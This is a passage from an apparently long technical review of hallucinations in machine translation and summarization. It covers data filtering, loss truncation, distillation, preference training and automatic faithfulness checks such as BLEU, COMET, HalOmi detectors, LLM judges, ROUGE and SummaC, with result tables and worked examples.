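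Their own method, DUAL, shortlists texts by diversity score, then picks the one for which the model's repeated attempts at a summary differ most. It skips texts whose summaries differ by more than a cutoff, because those are probably noise, and adds some texts at random. DUAL matched or beat random selection in all 12 combinations, but the researchers measured only ROUGE. They suggest factual consistency as a selection criterion for future work.

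*Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (Ioannou, Passali and colleagues, August 2026) proposes another method. It uses the diversity score to shortlist unlabelled texts, then looks among them for texts similar to the labelled examples on which the current model has the highest loss. With 150 labels, it was competitive with DUAL and far faster, because it chooses texts without generating summaries.

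With larger budgets, random selection did surprisingly well. BART needed 1,600 randomly chosen XSum examples to reach 90% of its score with the full training set, which was fewer than it needed with any other selection method. A random sample of that size probably covers most kinds of article in the dataset, so a more selective method can add little.

Ioannou and colleagues measured ROUGE and BERTScore, which both compare summaries with the references, but not faithfulness, which their method could plausibly make worse. In Kang and Hashimoto's sample of Gigaword headlines, those with unsupported facts had higher loss. A method that looks for more texts like the high-loss ones may therefore collect more of the unsupported references that loss truncation tries to remove. This risk would be much smaller if real annotators wrote faithful summaries.

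There is even less evidence about hallucination in translation. Tsvigun and colleagues cite three studies from 2009 to 2013 in which uncertainty selection beat random selection. At least two of these used statistical systems, which rarely hallucinate. Ioannou and colleagues describe a 2025 neural translation method by Azeemi and colleagues that combines uncertainty with diversity. All this work is about overall translation quality. No active-learning study in translation seems to have counted hallucinations, so it is unknown whether careful selection reduces them.

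### Removing unsupported references

Filtering is simpler because the labels already exist and the developer only has to find the bad ones. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, used software to list the names, dates, numbers and medical conditions in each reference. They removed an example if any of these details didn't appear in the source. They fine-tuned BART on the remaining examples and used the same kind of check to count outputs with unsupported details.

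The table compares training on all the examples with training on the filtered set. The task is to simplify a text in Cochrane, MedEasi and ASSET, and to summarize one in the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Examples, all | Examples, filtered | Outputs with unsupported details, all (%) | Same, filtered (%) | ROUGE-L, all | ROUGE-L, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 3,568 | 245 | 69.3 | 37.1 | 44.7 | 31.9 |
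| MedEasi (mostly medical sentences) | 1,397 | 857 | 35.7 | 9.7 | 45.7 | 44.4 |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 20,000 | 18,229 | 17.0 | 22.3 | 86.0 | 85.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 287,113 | 187,465 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 29.9 | 30.4 |
| XSum | 204,045 | 110,745 | 76.9 | 69.3 | 35.2 | 34.8 |

The most striking result is for Cochrane, where the share of outputs with unsupported details fell by nearly half after 93% of the examples were removed. Many of the references give the date of the researchers' last search for studies, as in "The evidence is current to September 2015", although the source doesn't include it. A model trained on these references learns to make up a date, as with the "Thursday" headline. The model trained on the 245 remaining examples didn't do this in the sample output that Flores and Cohan printed.

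The error rate improved, but ROUGE-L fell by almost 13 points. A second version of the filter, which deleted only the offending sentences and kept the rest of each reference, helps to explain both changes. It kept 3,479 of the Cochrane examples, yet the error rate still fell to 42.1% and ROUGE-L to 33.7. So most of the improvement came from removing bad sentences rather than from having fewer examples, and the smaller training set didn't cause most of the ROUGE loss either. As on XSum, a model loses points when it leaves out unsupported details that the test references contain.

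On CNN/DailyMail, deleting sentences worked much better than deleting examples. It lowered the error rate from 68.1% to 32.0% and raised ROUGE-L to 34.5, while keeping nearly all the examples. This agrees with Wan and Bansal's result on XSum, where correcting the references produced most of the improvement.

On ASSET, removing examples made the results slightly worse. Its references were already fairly clean, so there was little to gain. The difference may also be due to chance, because the test set was small and the researchers trained each model only once.

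Another likely reason for the modest improvement on XSum is that every model in the study started from a version of BART already fine-tuned on the unfiltered XSum data. Training on the filtered examples therefore had to undo behaviour the models had already learned, which is harder than not teaching it in the first place.

The measure is also crude. It counts true information that is not in the source as an error, and it misses names that appear in the source but are used wrongly in the output. A model can improve its score by mentioning fewer names and numbers, which would make some summaries less useful.

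### When loss truncation fails

Loss truncation, Kang and Hashimoto's method of dropping the training examples with the highest loss, does not need software that checks names. In Flores and Cohan's main tests, the cutoff excluded roughly the fifth of examples with the highest loss. The method can work only if unsupported references have a higher loss than supported ones. Flores and Cohan found no significant difference in loss between the two before fine-tuning, and an often very small difference after one pass through the data.

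| Dataset | Average loss, unsupported references | Average loss, supported references | Error rate, ordinary training (%) | Error rate, loss truncation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 0.651 | 0.437 | 69.3 | 42.7 |
| MedEasi | 0.080 | 0.032 | 35.7 | 4.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.134 | 0.112 | 68.1 | 58.8 |
| ASSET | 0.055 | 0.034 | 17.0 | 14.2 |
| XSum | 0.049 | 0.043 | 76.9 | 72.6 |

Cochrane and MedEasi had the largest gaps in loss between good and bad examples, and also the largest drops in the error rate. On XSum the losses of the two groups overlapped almost completely, so the cutoff removed good and bad examples at about the same rate.

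A second problem is that XSum has too many flawed references for a method that ignores only a fifth of the examples. The name-checking filter found unsupported details in 46% of XSum's training references, so even a perfect ranking would leave more than half of these in place.

Flores and Cohan suspected that ordinary words were obscuring the signal in the loss, since a reference contains far more of them than names and numbers, so they tried summing the loss over only names, dates and similar details. On Cochrane this cut the error rate from 42.7% to 20.6%, but ROUGE-L fell from 37.6 to 21.8, a much larger drop than with the original method. On XSum it did slightly worse than the original method. Unsupported names in XSum had a lower loss than supported ones, perhaps because the starting model had already learned to assign them high probability.

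### Learning from a teacher's translations

Machine-made labels avoid the cost of human labelling, except for any human labels used to train the model that makes them. In distillation, a small student model learns from a large teacher model's translations. The student usually translates better than a model of the same size trained on the original sentence pairs, partly because the teacher's translations are more regular and contain fewer misaligned sentences.

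Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, checked whether the student also inherits the teacher's faults. They trained a teacher, a student, and a baseline the same size as the student, trained on the original pairs, for each of five translation directions. They then had all three translate the training sources and counted oscillatory hallucinations, defined here as translations that repeat a pair of words about ten times or more without good reason.

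| Direction | Sentence pairs | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 48 million | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| German to English | 48 million | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Polish to English | 12 million | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| English to Polish | 12 million | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| French to German | 14 million | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.045 |

On average, the students had 31% more of these hallucinations than the baselines. The change ranged from an 8% fall for Polish to English to a 62% rise for French to German. Even the highest rate was only about 1 sentence in 1,400. On separate web text, the student's rate was higher than the baseline's in three of the five translation directions, about the same in one and lower in one.

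The students also had about 14% more detached hallucinations, which the researchers detected by looking for translations that were repeated for at least five different sources. Yet the students had better BLEU scores than the baselines in every direction. BLEU did not reveal the increase in hallucinations, as in Raunak's earlier experiments with misaligned pairs.

The students made some errors that their teachers did not. Given only the words "Electrical industry in Dominican", one student translated them and added "AmarillasLatinas.net", a website name that ended the full sentence in training. Its teacher did not add the name when given the same words. But when the original pairs were of poor quality, the students' translations of the sources scored higher on an automatic measure than those of the teacher or the baseline. The teacher had reproduced few of the bad references, so its translations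 acted as a kind of filter.

Dankers and Raunak avoided the extra oscillatory hallucinations by fine-tuning each teacher for 200 steps before using it to generate the training translations. They used 500,000 examples that the teacher already translated with high confidence and very close to the reference. This cut the students' rate of oscillatory hallucinations by 59% on average and hardly changed their BLEU scores. Combined with the 31% increase, that would put the students at roughly half the baselines' rate. Fine-tuning on random examples instead raised the students' rate by about 10%, so the reduction depended on the choice of examples.

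Another, simpler remedy was to have the teachers track several partial translations at once, instead of always choosing the most probable next token as in the main experiment. This brought the students' rate below the baseline's in the directions tested.

It is unclear how these results apply to languages with little data, because the smallest collection had 12 million pairs, which would be mid-resource on Alastruey and colleagues' scale. A teacher trained on 100,000 pairs would hallucinate far more and produce far worse translations for its student to learn from. But a student for such a language might still gain from a good multilingual teacher, as SMaLL100 seems to have done.

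### Several translations of each sentence

In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used NLLB-200, Meta's 200-language translation model, as the teacher for students with only 65 million parameters. The languages were English, Swahili, Igbo and Bambara. The method needs no parallel text beyond what was used to train the teacher. For Bambara, the researchers could find only about 108,000 sentences of ordinary, non-parallel text.

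In ordinary distillation, the student trains on one translation of each source sentence, but here it trained on up to ten. In some experiments these were the ten most probable translations a search could find. In others, the teacher generated each token partly at random, which gave more varied but individually worse translations. With 100,000 source sentences, students trained on ten varied translations of each usually did better than those trained on only the most probable one. For English to Swahili, this advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the best of each sentence's ten random translations, so the variety itself seems to help.

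One likely reason is exposure bias. A student model that was shown ten ways to begin a translation has had more training in continuing from an imperfect start.

Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues looked for hallucinations by using sentence vectors to measure how similar each output was in meaning to the reference. They compared these scores with those for mismatched references, which stand in for complete hallucinations. In most directions, students trained on several translations produced fewer outputs with suspiciously low similarity. The exception was English to Bambara, where the teacher was weakest and students trained on the ten most probable translations seemed to hallucinate more than those trained on one.

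The researchers think that a weak teacher can produce few good translations, so a search for ten has to include bad ones. This is consistent with the remedy in the previous experiment, where Dankers and Raunak's teachers also searched more widely but each student was still trained on only the best result.

The study presents its results as graphs without hallucination rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It shows that ten machine translations are often better than one. Because it has no student trained on human translations, it doesn't show whether machine-made labels cause more or fewer hallucinations than human ones. The advantage of ten translations over one in general quality shrank as the number of source sentences grew to a million.

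### Hallucinations as examples of what not to write

In distillation, a teacher's hallucinations are a problem because the student learns to imitate them. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, made use of hallucinations instead. Their work at Apple trains a model on pairs of translations, one to prefer and one to avoid. They began with ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, and made the pairs automatically:

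1. Have the model translate millions of English news sentences.
2. Use BLASER, a quality estimation model, to flag translations whose meaning is far from the source.
3. For each flagged sentence, have the model write 40 alternatives and keep the one closest in meaning to the source.
4. If BLASER accepts the alternative, save it as the preferred translation and the hallucination as the one to avoid.

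Collecting the pairs took a lot of text because hallucinations were rare. The model hallucinated on 0.46% of the sentences it translated into Chinese but only about 0.01% of those it translated into German. Ten million English sentences gave 671 pairs for German, while two million gave 8,349 for Chinese.

For a source $S$, a preferred translation $y^{+}$ and a hallucinated one $y^{-}$, training minimises

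$$-\log P(y^{+} \mid S) \; - \; \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y^{+} \mid S)}{P(y^{-} \mid S)}\right)$$

The first part is the usual log loss on the good translation. In the second, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. This part is large when the model finds the hallucination more probable than the good translation, and shrinks as the gap reverses. Ordinary likelihood training has nothing like it, since it only ever shows the model what to write. (The version Tang and colleagues finally used also takes account of how much better the preferred translation is.)

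They mixed these pairs with others chosen for general quality, because training on hallucinations alone could make ordinary translations worse. The hallucination rate fell by an average of 96% across five target languages, and overall quality was preserved. The rate also fell by 89% in three languages for which they had made no pairs, so the model seems to have learned more than to avoid particular sentences.

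BLASER was used both to choose the training pairs and to measure the result, much as the detectors were in Xia and colleagues' experiment. A model could therefore learn to avoid only the hallucinations that BLASER detects. Native speakers agreed that 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones had severe errors, which is somewhat reassuring. But they checked translations from before the new training, and checking flagged translations can't reveal the errors BLASER missed.

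The method needs no new human labels, so it is attractive for languages that have few, but it relies on a model that can usually produce a better translation. For Icelandic, the language with the least data of the five, the model produced an acceptable alternative for 98% of the flagged sentences. For a language like Dinka, where some models invent nearly everything, all 40 alternatives might also be hallucinations.

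## Automatic checks for translations

Nobody can check millions of translations by hand, so most of the large hallucination counts above came from software. Developers also use automatic scores to compare models, but the common ones measure general quality and can rate a dangerous translation above a good one.

### A wrong dose with a high score

Take the leaflet sentence again, with "Do not take more than two tablets a day." as the reference. BLEU compares the words of a translation with those of the reference:

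$$\mathrm{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, $p_2$ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to sequences of four. $B$ lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference. If a model writes "ten" instead of "two", 9 of the 10 words still match (the full stop counts as one), as do 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 sequences of four. That gives a BLEU score of 66 out of 100.

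chrF does much the same with sequences of one to six characters. It gives more weight to how much of the reference the translation covers than to how much of the translation matches.

| Translation | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Do not take more than ten tablets a day. | 66 | 84 |
| Take more than two tablets a day. | 65 | 82 |
| Take no more than two tablets per day. | 32 | 63 |

The last translation is the only safe one, but it scores lowest because it words the instruction differently. Both metrics count a wrong number the same as any other word that doesn't match.

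COMET is a learned metric that uses a language model to turn the source, the translation and the reference into vectors, then calculates a score from them. Its developers trained it on human ratings of earlier translations, so it should penalise harmless rewording less. But each vector represents a whole sentence, of which one number is a small part, and COMET does not check numbers separately. A translation with the wrong dose may well get a high score from COMET too.

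### What an average hides

Papers usually report one score for a whole test set. If a model that averages 85 out of 100 on COMET started to hallucinate on 1 sentence in 100, its average would fall by only 0.85 points, even if every hallucination scored zero.

That drop is too small to attract attention. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round of a yearly contest for translation metrics run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). It calculates that two systems' scores must differ by 1.7 points on COMET, or 3 on BLEU, for an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly. By that standard, the model could ruin nearly 1 sentence in 50 before its COMET score fell enough to be a clear warning. M2M-100's average hallucination rates in mid- and high-resource languages were all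 below 0.3%, so they would hardly show in its score.

### Five ways to detect a hallucination

Detectors examine one translation at a time. The simplest checks for oscillatory hallucinations by counting repeated phrases. It counts how often the most frequent four-word sequence in the output appears, does the same for the source, and flags the translation if the output's count is higher by some cutoff, such as 2. Comparing with the source helps avoid flagging song choruses and other texts that repeat on purpose.

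This method misses short loops. In "Do not take more than more than more than two tablets a day", the sequence "more than more than" occurs twice. No four-word sequence in the German source occurs more than once, so the difference is only 1. The method also misses any detached hallucination that doesn't repeat itself.

ALTI+ measures how much the source influenced the output. It uses the translation model's internal calculations to estimate how much each source token, and each earlier output token, contributed to the next one. If $a_{ij}$ is the contribution of source token $i$ to output token $j$, the score for an output of $m$ tokens from a source of $n$ tokens is

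$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ij}$$

A low ALTI+ score means the model wrote mostly from its own earlier words. Guerreiro and colleagues used this check and the count of repeated phrases to measure hallucinations in M2M-100. ALTI+ needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial translation services don't give. It can also miss a wrong dose, because a model that turns "zwei" (two) into "ten" may still have relied heavily on the source.

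Sequence probability takes less computation, since the model already calculates it while translating. It is the average log probability the model gave to the tokens in its output, calculated like the log loss in training but without the minus sign. A low value suggests model uncertainty, but correct rare words also lower it, and a model can give a wrong translation a high probability.

The other two detectors need only the source and the translation, so they work with any translation system. LaBSE is a separate model that turns sentences in different languages into vectors, with similar vectors for sentences that have similar meanings. The detector measures the angle between the vectors of the source and the translation. Like COMET, it compares whole sentences, so small errors barely change its score, and it works poorly for languages that made up little of its training data.

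Quality estimation models such as CometKiwi learn from human ratings, as COMET does, but score a translation without a reference. They can miss errors that begin partway through a text. Lavie and colleagues describe CoDrift, a set of test translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. CometKiwi and MetricX, a Google metric, often gave these translations high scores.

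### How the detectors compared on HalOmi

To compare detectors, researchers need translations that people have already checked. Dale and colleagues built *HalOmi* for this, using a small version of NLLB-200. It covers 18 translation directions, between English and five high-resource languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish), between English and three low-resource ones (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba), and between Spanish and Yoruba. *OTTAWA* (2024), which uses the same data to test a detector based on matching words between source and translation, reports 2,865 examples in total, with 145 to 197 in each direction.

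Dale and colleagues paired translations with different labels and scored each detector by how often it ranked the worse one as more suspicious. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The best score for hallucinations was 0.89 in high-resource directions and 0.79 in low-resource ones, where hallucinations are most common.

Sequence probability and LaBSE both did well in high-resource directions. Most of the external models did much worse in low-resource directions, where a check based on an entailment model, which tests whether the source and translation imply each other, was almost no better than chance. Sequence probability was the most stable of the older methods. BLASER, the quality estimation model that Tang and colleagues later used to collect hallucinations, was the exception among the external models. It matched the best methods in high-resource directions and beat them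 in low-resource ones, probably because its developers had trained it on far more languages.

Earlier papers reported that several methods beat sequence probability, but each paper tested only one language pair. One of those methods looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention, the mechanism that links output tokens to source tokens. It had worked well on German and English but was close to chance on *HalOmi*.

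The table shows four of the English-to-Spanish examples. Lower values are more suspicious for every measure. "Use of source" is a reversed form of ALTI+ that measures how much the model used each source token.

| Source and output | Human label | Sequence probability | Source contribution | Use of source | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kemet.", left unchanged | Correct | −2.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
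| A date and time, turned into a sentence about a social security bill | Hallucination | −2.40 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Two sentences about a tomb, with the second left out | Omission | −0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| "Speaker of the House", with "of Representatives" added | Hallucination | −0.39 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

All the measures are low for the invented bill. Sequence probability is even lower for "Kemet.", which is a correct translation but short and rare. The omission shows up mainly in the use of the source, and the reversed form of ALTI+ was the best detector of omissions overall. None of the measures detects the added "of Representatives", but few readers would call it an error, since it completes the chamber's name.

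All the translations in *HalOmi* come from one model, which Dale and colleagues prevented from repeating any sequence of four tokens, so the dataset can't show how well counting repeated phrases works as a check. They also used several of the detectors to pick suspicious translations for annotation, so errors that all of those detectors missed could enter only through the random part of the sample. The detectors' scores may therefore be too high.

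Dale and colleagues also tested detectors on artificial hallucinations, which they created by disturbing the model until it failed. They found that results on these translations poorly predicted how detectors perform on natural hallucinations.

### Finding the wrong words

xCOMET gives a translation an overall score and marks the parts it predicts are wrong, with the severity of each error, which helps an editor find what to fix. Its developers trained it on translations in which people had marked errors under a scheme called MQM. The two versions have 3.5 billion and 10.7 billion parameters, and both can work with or without a reference translation.

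GEMBA-MQM needs no such training. It uses short instructions and a few examples to prompt a large language model to list errors with their type and severity. The model receives both the source and the translation, so it has a good chance of detecting that "zwei" became "ten".

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, describe a newer judge that prompts GPT-4.1 mini three times:

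1. The accuracy prompt includes the source and the translation, and asks for mistranslations, additions, omissions and hallucinations.
2. The fluency prompt includes only the translation, so that differences from the source don't influence the judgement of the language.
3. The consistency prompt includes the whole translated document, and asks whether names and terms stay the same.

Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, with hallucinated content always at 4, and the final score is minus the total.

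When Kim and colleagues ranked the translation systems in WMT26, human edits of machine translations came first, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. Human ratings weren't available yet, so the automatic judge may have been right that the translations written from scratch were rougher. But it may also have penalised translators for departing from the structure of the source, which would be a serious fault in a check for faithfulness.

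Language models are also bad at giving the position of an error. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), at least 80% of the character positions the models gave didn't match the words they quoted. The researchers ignored the positions and searched for the quoted words instead.

They then measured agreement between the models and human annotators on English–German and Chinese–English translations. The table gives F1, which combines the shares of each annotator's marked errors that the other also marked. Two errors matched if they were of the same type and shared at least one character.

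| Error type | Two people | Gemini 2.5 Flash and a person | GPT-OSS-120B and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 37 | 35 | 37 |
| Omission | 36 | 30 | 14 |
| Addition | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Untranslated text | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The models came close to human agreement on mistranslations but did worse on additions and omissions, which matter a lot for faithfulness. People also agreed with each other less than one might expect. The passages were several sentences long, and neither model was among the best available in 2026.

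### Asking questions of the source and the translation

Another kind of check tests facts one by one. A language model writes questions that the source answers, such as "How many tablets may a patient take in a day?" It answers them once from the source and once from the translation, and software compares the answers. If the translation gave the wrong dose, the answers might be "two" and "ten". AskQE, a method from 2025, first translates the translation back into the source language, so a doctor who can't read the translation can still see which answer changed.

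Questions based on the source should work well for finding wrong numbers and missing instructions, if the model generates questions about them. They work less well for additions. If a translation adds advice to avoid alcohol, no question based on the source will mention alcohol. Questions based on the translation would reveal the addition, because the source would not contain the answer. Translating the text back can also introduce new errors or accidentally correct the original one.

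### The WMT25 results

WMT25 tested metrics in 16 translation directions. The first score in the table measures how well a metric's ranking of whole translation systems agreed with human ratings, and the second measures the same for its ranking of individual translations of the same passage. Both scores are on a scale up to 100 and cover the 14 directions that had reference translations.

| Metric | What it compares or reads | Ranking systems | Ranking single translations |
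|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | Source and translation | 84.9 | 48.9 |
| Claude 4, prompted | Source and translation | 83.3 | 35.2 |
| chrF | Translation and reference | 78.9 | 55.4 |
| BLEU | Translation and reference | 77.0 | 54.3 |
| COMET | Source, translation and reference | 70.9 | 53.9 |
| Sentinel | Translation only | 57.2 | 49.4 |
| CometKiwi | Source and translation | 52.6 | 48.4 |

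The language models were best at ranking translation systems, but they did worse than chrF, which only compares characters, at judging single translations. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the simple metrics did. They suggest that the unusually difficult, paragraph-length sources and the wider range of languages may have contributed.

Sentinel's score is the most worrying. The organisers included it as a control because it gets neither the source nor the reference, so it can't check whether a translation is faithful. It still did slightly better than CometKiwi on both measures, and slightly better than GPT-4.1 on single translations. A metric can therefore agree fairly well with human ratings by scoring the language alone, so this agreement is weak evidence that it can detect unfaithful translations.

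COMET ranks low partly because some developers train their translation models to score well on it, which makes it less reliable for judging those models. When the organisers left out systems likely to have been trained this way, COMET's score for ranking systems rose from 70.9 to 77.0. The organisers advise against evaluating a model with any metric used in its training, which is what Tang and colleagues did with BLASER.

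The organisers also tested whether metrics could find catastrophic translations, which they defined as those that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. In Serbian, many of these used the Latin alphabet instead of the requested Cyrillic. A second annotator found the catastrophic Serbian translations with an F1 of 86%, while the best automatic method, GPT-4.1, reached 74%. In Bhojpuri, the second annotator reached 78%, and the best automatic method, which was not GPT-4.1, reached 67%. In Icelandic, GPT-4.1 did better than the second annotator, with 54% against 46%. The automatic results are optimistic because the organisers chose each metric's cutoff using the test data.

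Marking the exact location of errors was much harder. The three main entries reached an average character-level F1 of only 9% to 13%, and xCOMET reached 12% to 13%. Lavie and colleagues report 47% for a second human annotator, although their figures for the individual translation directions average 40%.

Both averages combine very different results across languages. Human agreement was 93% in Maasai, where annotators often marked a whole passage as wrong, and 12% in Japanese. The best entry reached 10% in Japanese, so it matched the first annotator nearly as well as the second annotator did. Counting by character also gives long errors the most weight. The wrong "ten" in the leaflet counts as three characters, while a hallucinated paragraph counts as hundreds.

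### Better judges in 2026

The human labels may explain some of the poor results. For *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists marked errors in 600 English–Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25. Measured against these experts, the original WMT annotators had a recall of only 12%, meaning they missed most of the marked errors. If that is typical, a real error found by an automatic method can be counted as a false alarm because the WMT annotators missed it.

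The table shows each method's agreement with the experts. The last column is the share of severe errors that each method found. The F1 figures aren't comparable with WMT25's because the scoring differs.

| Who or what marked the errors | F1 | Severe errors found |
|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 21 | 27 |
| xCOMET, larger version | 24 | 34 |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 31 | 45 |
| Another expert | 46 | 65 |
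| ORBIT, several models combined | 52 | 82 |

In ORBIT, Popov and colleagues' method, three language models mark errors separately, and a further prompt merges their lists. It found more of the severe errors than another expert did, at about a twentieth of the cost. The quality of the examples in the prompt mattered. An earlier version of the judge did slightly worse with examples from WMT's annotations than with none. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the problem with noisy reference summaries.

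For WMT26 (2026), the organisers began scoring located errors by pairing each predicted error with a human-marked one and weighting it by severity. A major error counts four times as much as a minor one. A wrong dose can therefore count as much as a long hallucination. Omissions have a separate field because missing content leaves no words in the translation to mark.

Language models now also lead at scoring single translations. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, reproduces official WMT26 results for eight translation directions. One of the measures is how closely differences between a metric's scores follow differences between human ratings. On this measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.735, against 0.610 for COMET, 0.601 for chrF and 0.426 for CometKiwi. WMT25 used a different measure, which could explain some of the change, but the gap is large.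 Neither language model needed a reference translation. Tencent's own judge, which prompts Gemini 3.6 Flash to check a list of error types, scored slightly higher, at 0.744.

Smaller open models may be good enough for some purposes, which matters to a hospital that can't send patients' documents to an outside company. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score translations, mark errors and suggest corrections in one step. The models ranked translation systems better than traditional learned metrics did. But a hospital needs good judgements of single translations, and WMT25 showed that ranking systems well doesn't guarantee them.

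Language models used as judges can also be weakest in the languages that most need checking. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) used a language model's scores as the reward when training Cohere's translation model. This made translations more accurate in some respects but worse in a few low-resource languages. They attribute the decline to the judge's poor knowledge of those languages, and they had to add another round of training to correct it.

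## Automatic checks for summaries

A summary is usually in the same language as its source, so software can compare the two directly. But a good summary leaves out most of the source, so a check can't treat missing content as an error. The evidence for one short sentence may also lie in several parts of a long document. Many papers avoid these difficulties by comparing the summary with a reference summary, but this doesn't test whether the summary is faithful to its source.

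### How ROUGE rewards a shared mistake

Take this invented news item:

> Ana Ruiz opened a bakery in Leeds in 2019. It employed 12 people. The bakery closed in 2023.

Suppose a journalist who knew more than this wrote the reference "High rents have closed a bakery in Leeds." The usual version of ROUGE-1 is

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{s + r}$$

where $m$ is the number of matching words, $s$ the length of the summary and $r$ the length of the reference, which is 8 words here. The table multiplies the scores by 100.

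| Summary | Supported by the source? | Matching words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rents closed a bakery in Leeds. | No | 7 of 7 | 93 |
| A bakery in Leeds closed in 2023. | Yes | 5 of 7 | 67 |
| Low sales closed a bakery in Leeds. | No | 5 of 7 | 67 |

ROUGE gives the highest score to the summary that repeats the unsupported reason from the reference. It gives the same score to the faithful summary and the one with a different made-up reason, because it never uses the source and so can't distinguish them. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) also points out that ROUGE gives a summary a higher score for sharing unsupported content with the reference. This must happen often on XSum, where most references are unfaithful.

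*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that the summarisation systems that scored best on ROUGE and similar metrics at the time still had hallucinated content in 25% of their summaries.

A change that makes summaries more faithful can lower ROUGE. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) had models write several summaries of each source, then built a final summary from the best sentences, chosen partly by a factuality score. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model summarizing groups of related news articles, the average score from MiniCheck, a check described below, rose from 60 to 83, while ROUGE fell. In a blind comparison, people also rated the final summaries as more consistent with their sources.

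### Names, dates and numbers

Entity overlap is the simplest check that uses the source, and it works much like Flores and Cohan's filter for training examples. Its score is the share of names, dates and numbers in the summary that also occur in the source. The score is easy to understand, and a person can quickly look up each item missing from the source.

"The bakery closed in 2019" passes this check, because the source contains 2019 as the year the bakery opened. "The bakery had a dozen employees" may fail it, if the software doesn't match "a dozen" to 12. Entity overlap is therefore better at finding extrinsic errors than intrinsic ones, and it misses any extrinsic error that involves no names or numbers, such as the high rents.

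### Entailment and the SummaC calculation

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely it is that the premise implies the hypothesis. To check a summary, developers use the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Many entailment models learned from pairs of short texts, though, and do badly when the premise is a whole article. SummaC gets around this by comparing single sentences. Its zero-shot version, SummaC-ZS, needs no training beyond that of the entailment model:

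1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Score every source sentence against every summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, keep only the best score from any source sentence.
4. Average these best scores.

If $e_{ij}$ is the score for source sentence $i$ as premise and summary sentence $j$ as hypothesis, and the summary has $m$ sentences, the result is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i \, e_{ij}$$

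Suppose a model summarises the bakery item as "Ana Ruiz opened a bakery in Leeds. It had 20 employees." The scores in this table are invented.

| Source sentence | "Ana Ruiz opened a bakery in Leeds." | "It had 20 employees." |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz opened a bakery in Leeds in 2019. | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| It employed 12 people. | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| The bakery closed in 2023. | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Best score | 0.98 | 0.04 |

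The average of 0.98 and 0.04 is 0.51, and the low score in the last column correctly points to the wrong number.

If the summary says "The bakery lasted about four years" instead of "It had 20 employees", the new sentence follows from the source, but only by combining the opening and closing dates. Neither source sentence implies it alone, so its best score might be 0.10. The average is then 0.54, and a fully supported summary scores hardly better than one with a wrong number. Good summaries often combine facts this way, so the method tends to penalise them and favour copying.

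Taking the best score can also make the check too lenient. If one sentence of an article reports an accusation as fact and the next withdraws it, a summary that repeats the accusation still gets a high score from the earlier sentence. Averaging also hides errors, since a ten-sentence summary with nine scores of 0.98 and one of 0.04 still scores 0.89 overall. Another version, SummaC-Conv, combines the scores with a small trained layer instead of taking the best one, but it still begins with pairs of single sentences.

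Developers can also use an entailment model during generation, to steer the summarization model away from an unsupported name before it finishes the sentence. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing checks can judge unfinished sentences. On summaries that a language model had slightly altered, MiniCheck had an F1 of 72.9 for detecting unfaithful text. On text with naturally occurring hallucinations, its F1 was only 33.3. Errors were probably rarer in the natural text, which by itself lowers F1, so natural errors may not be as much harder to detect as the gap suggests. A small model that the researchers trained on unfinished sentences scored 78.1 on the altered summaries and 47.6 on the natural text.

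### What the trained checks learned from

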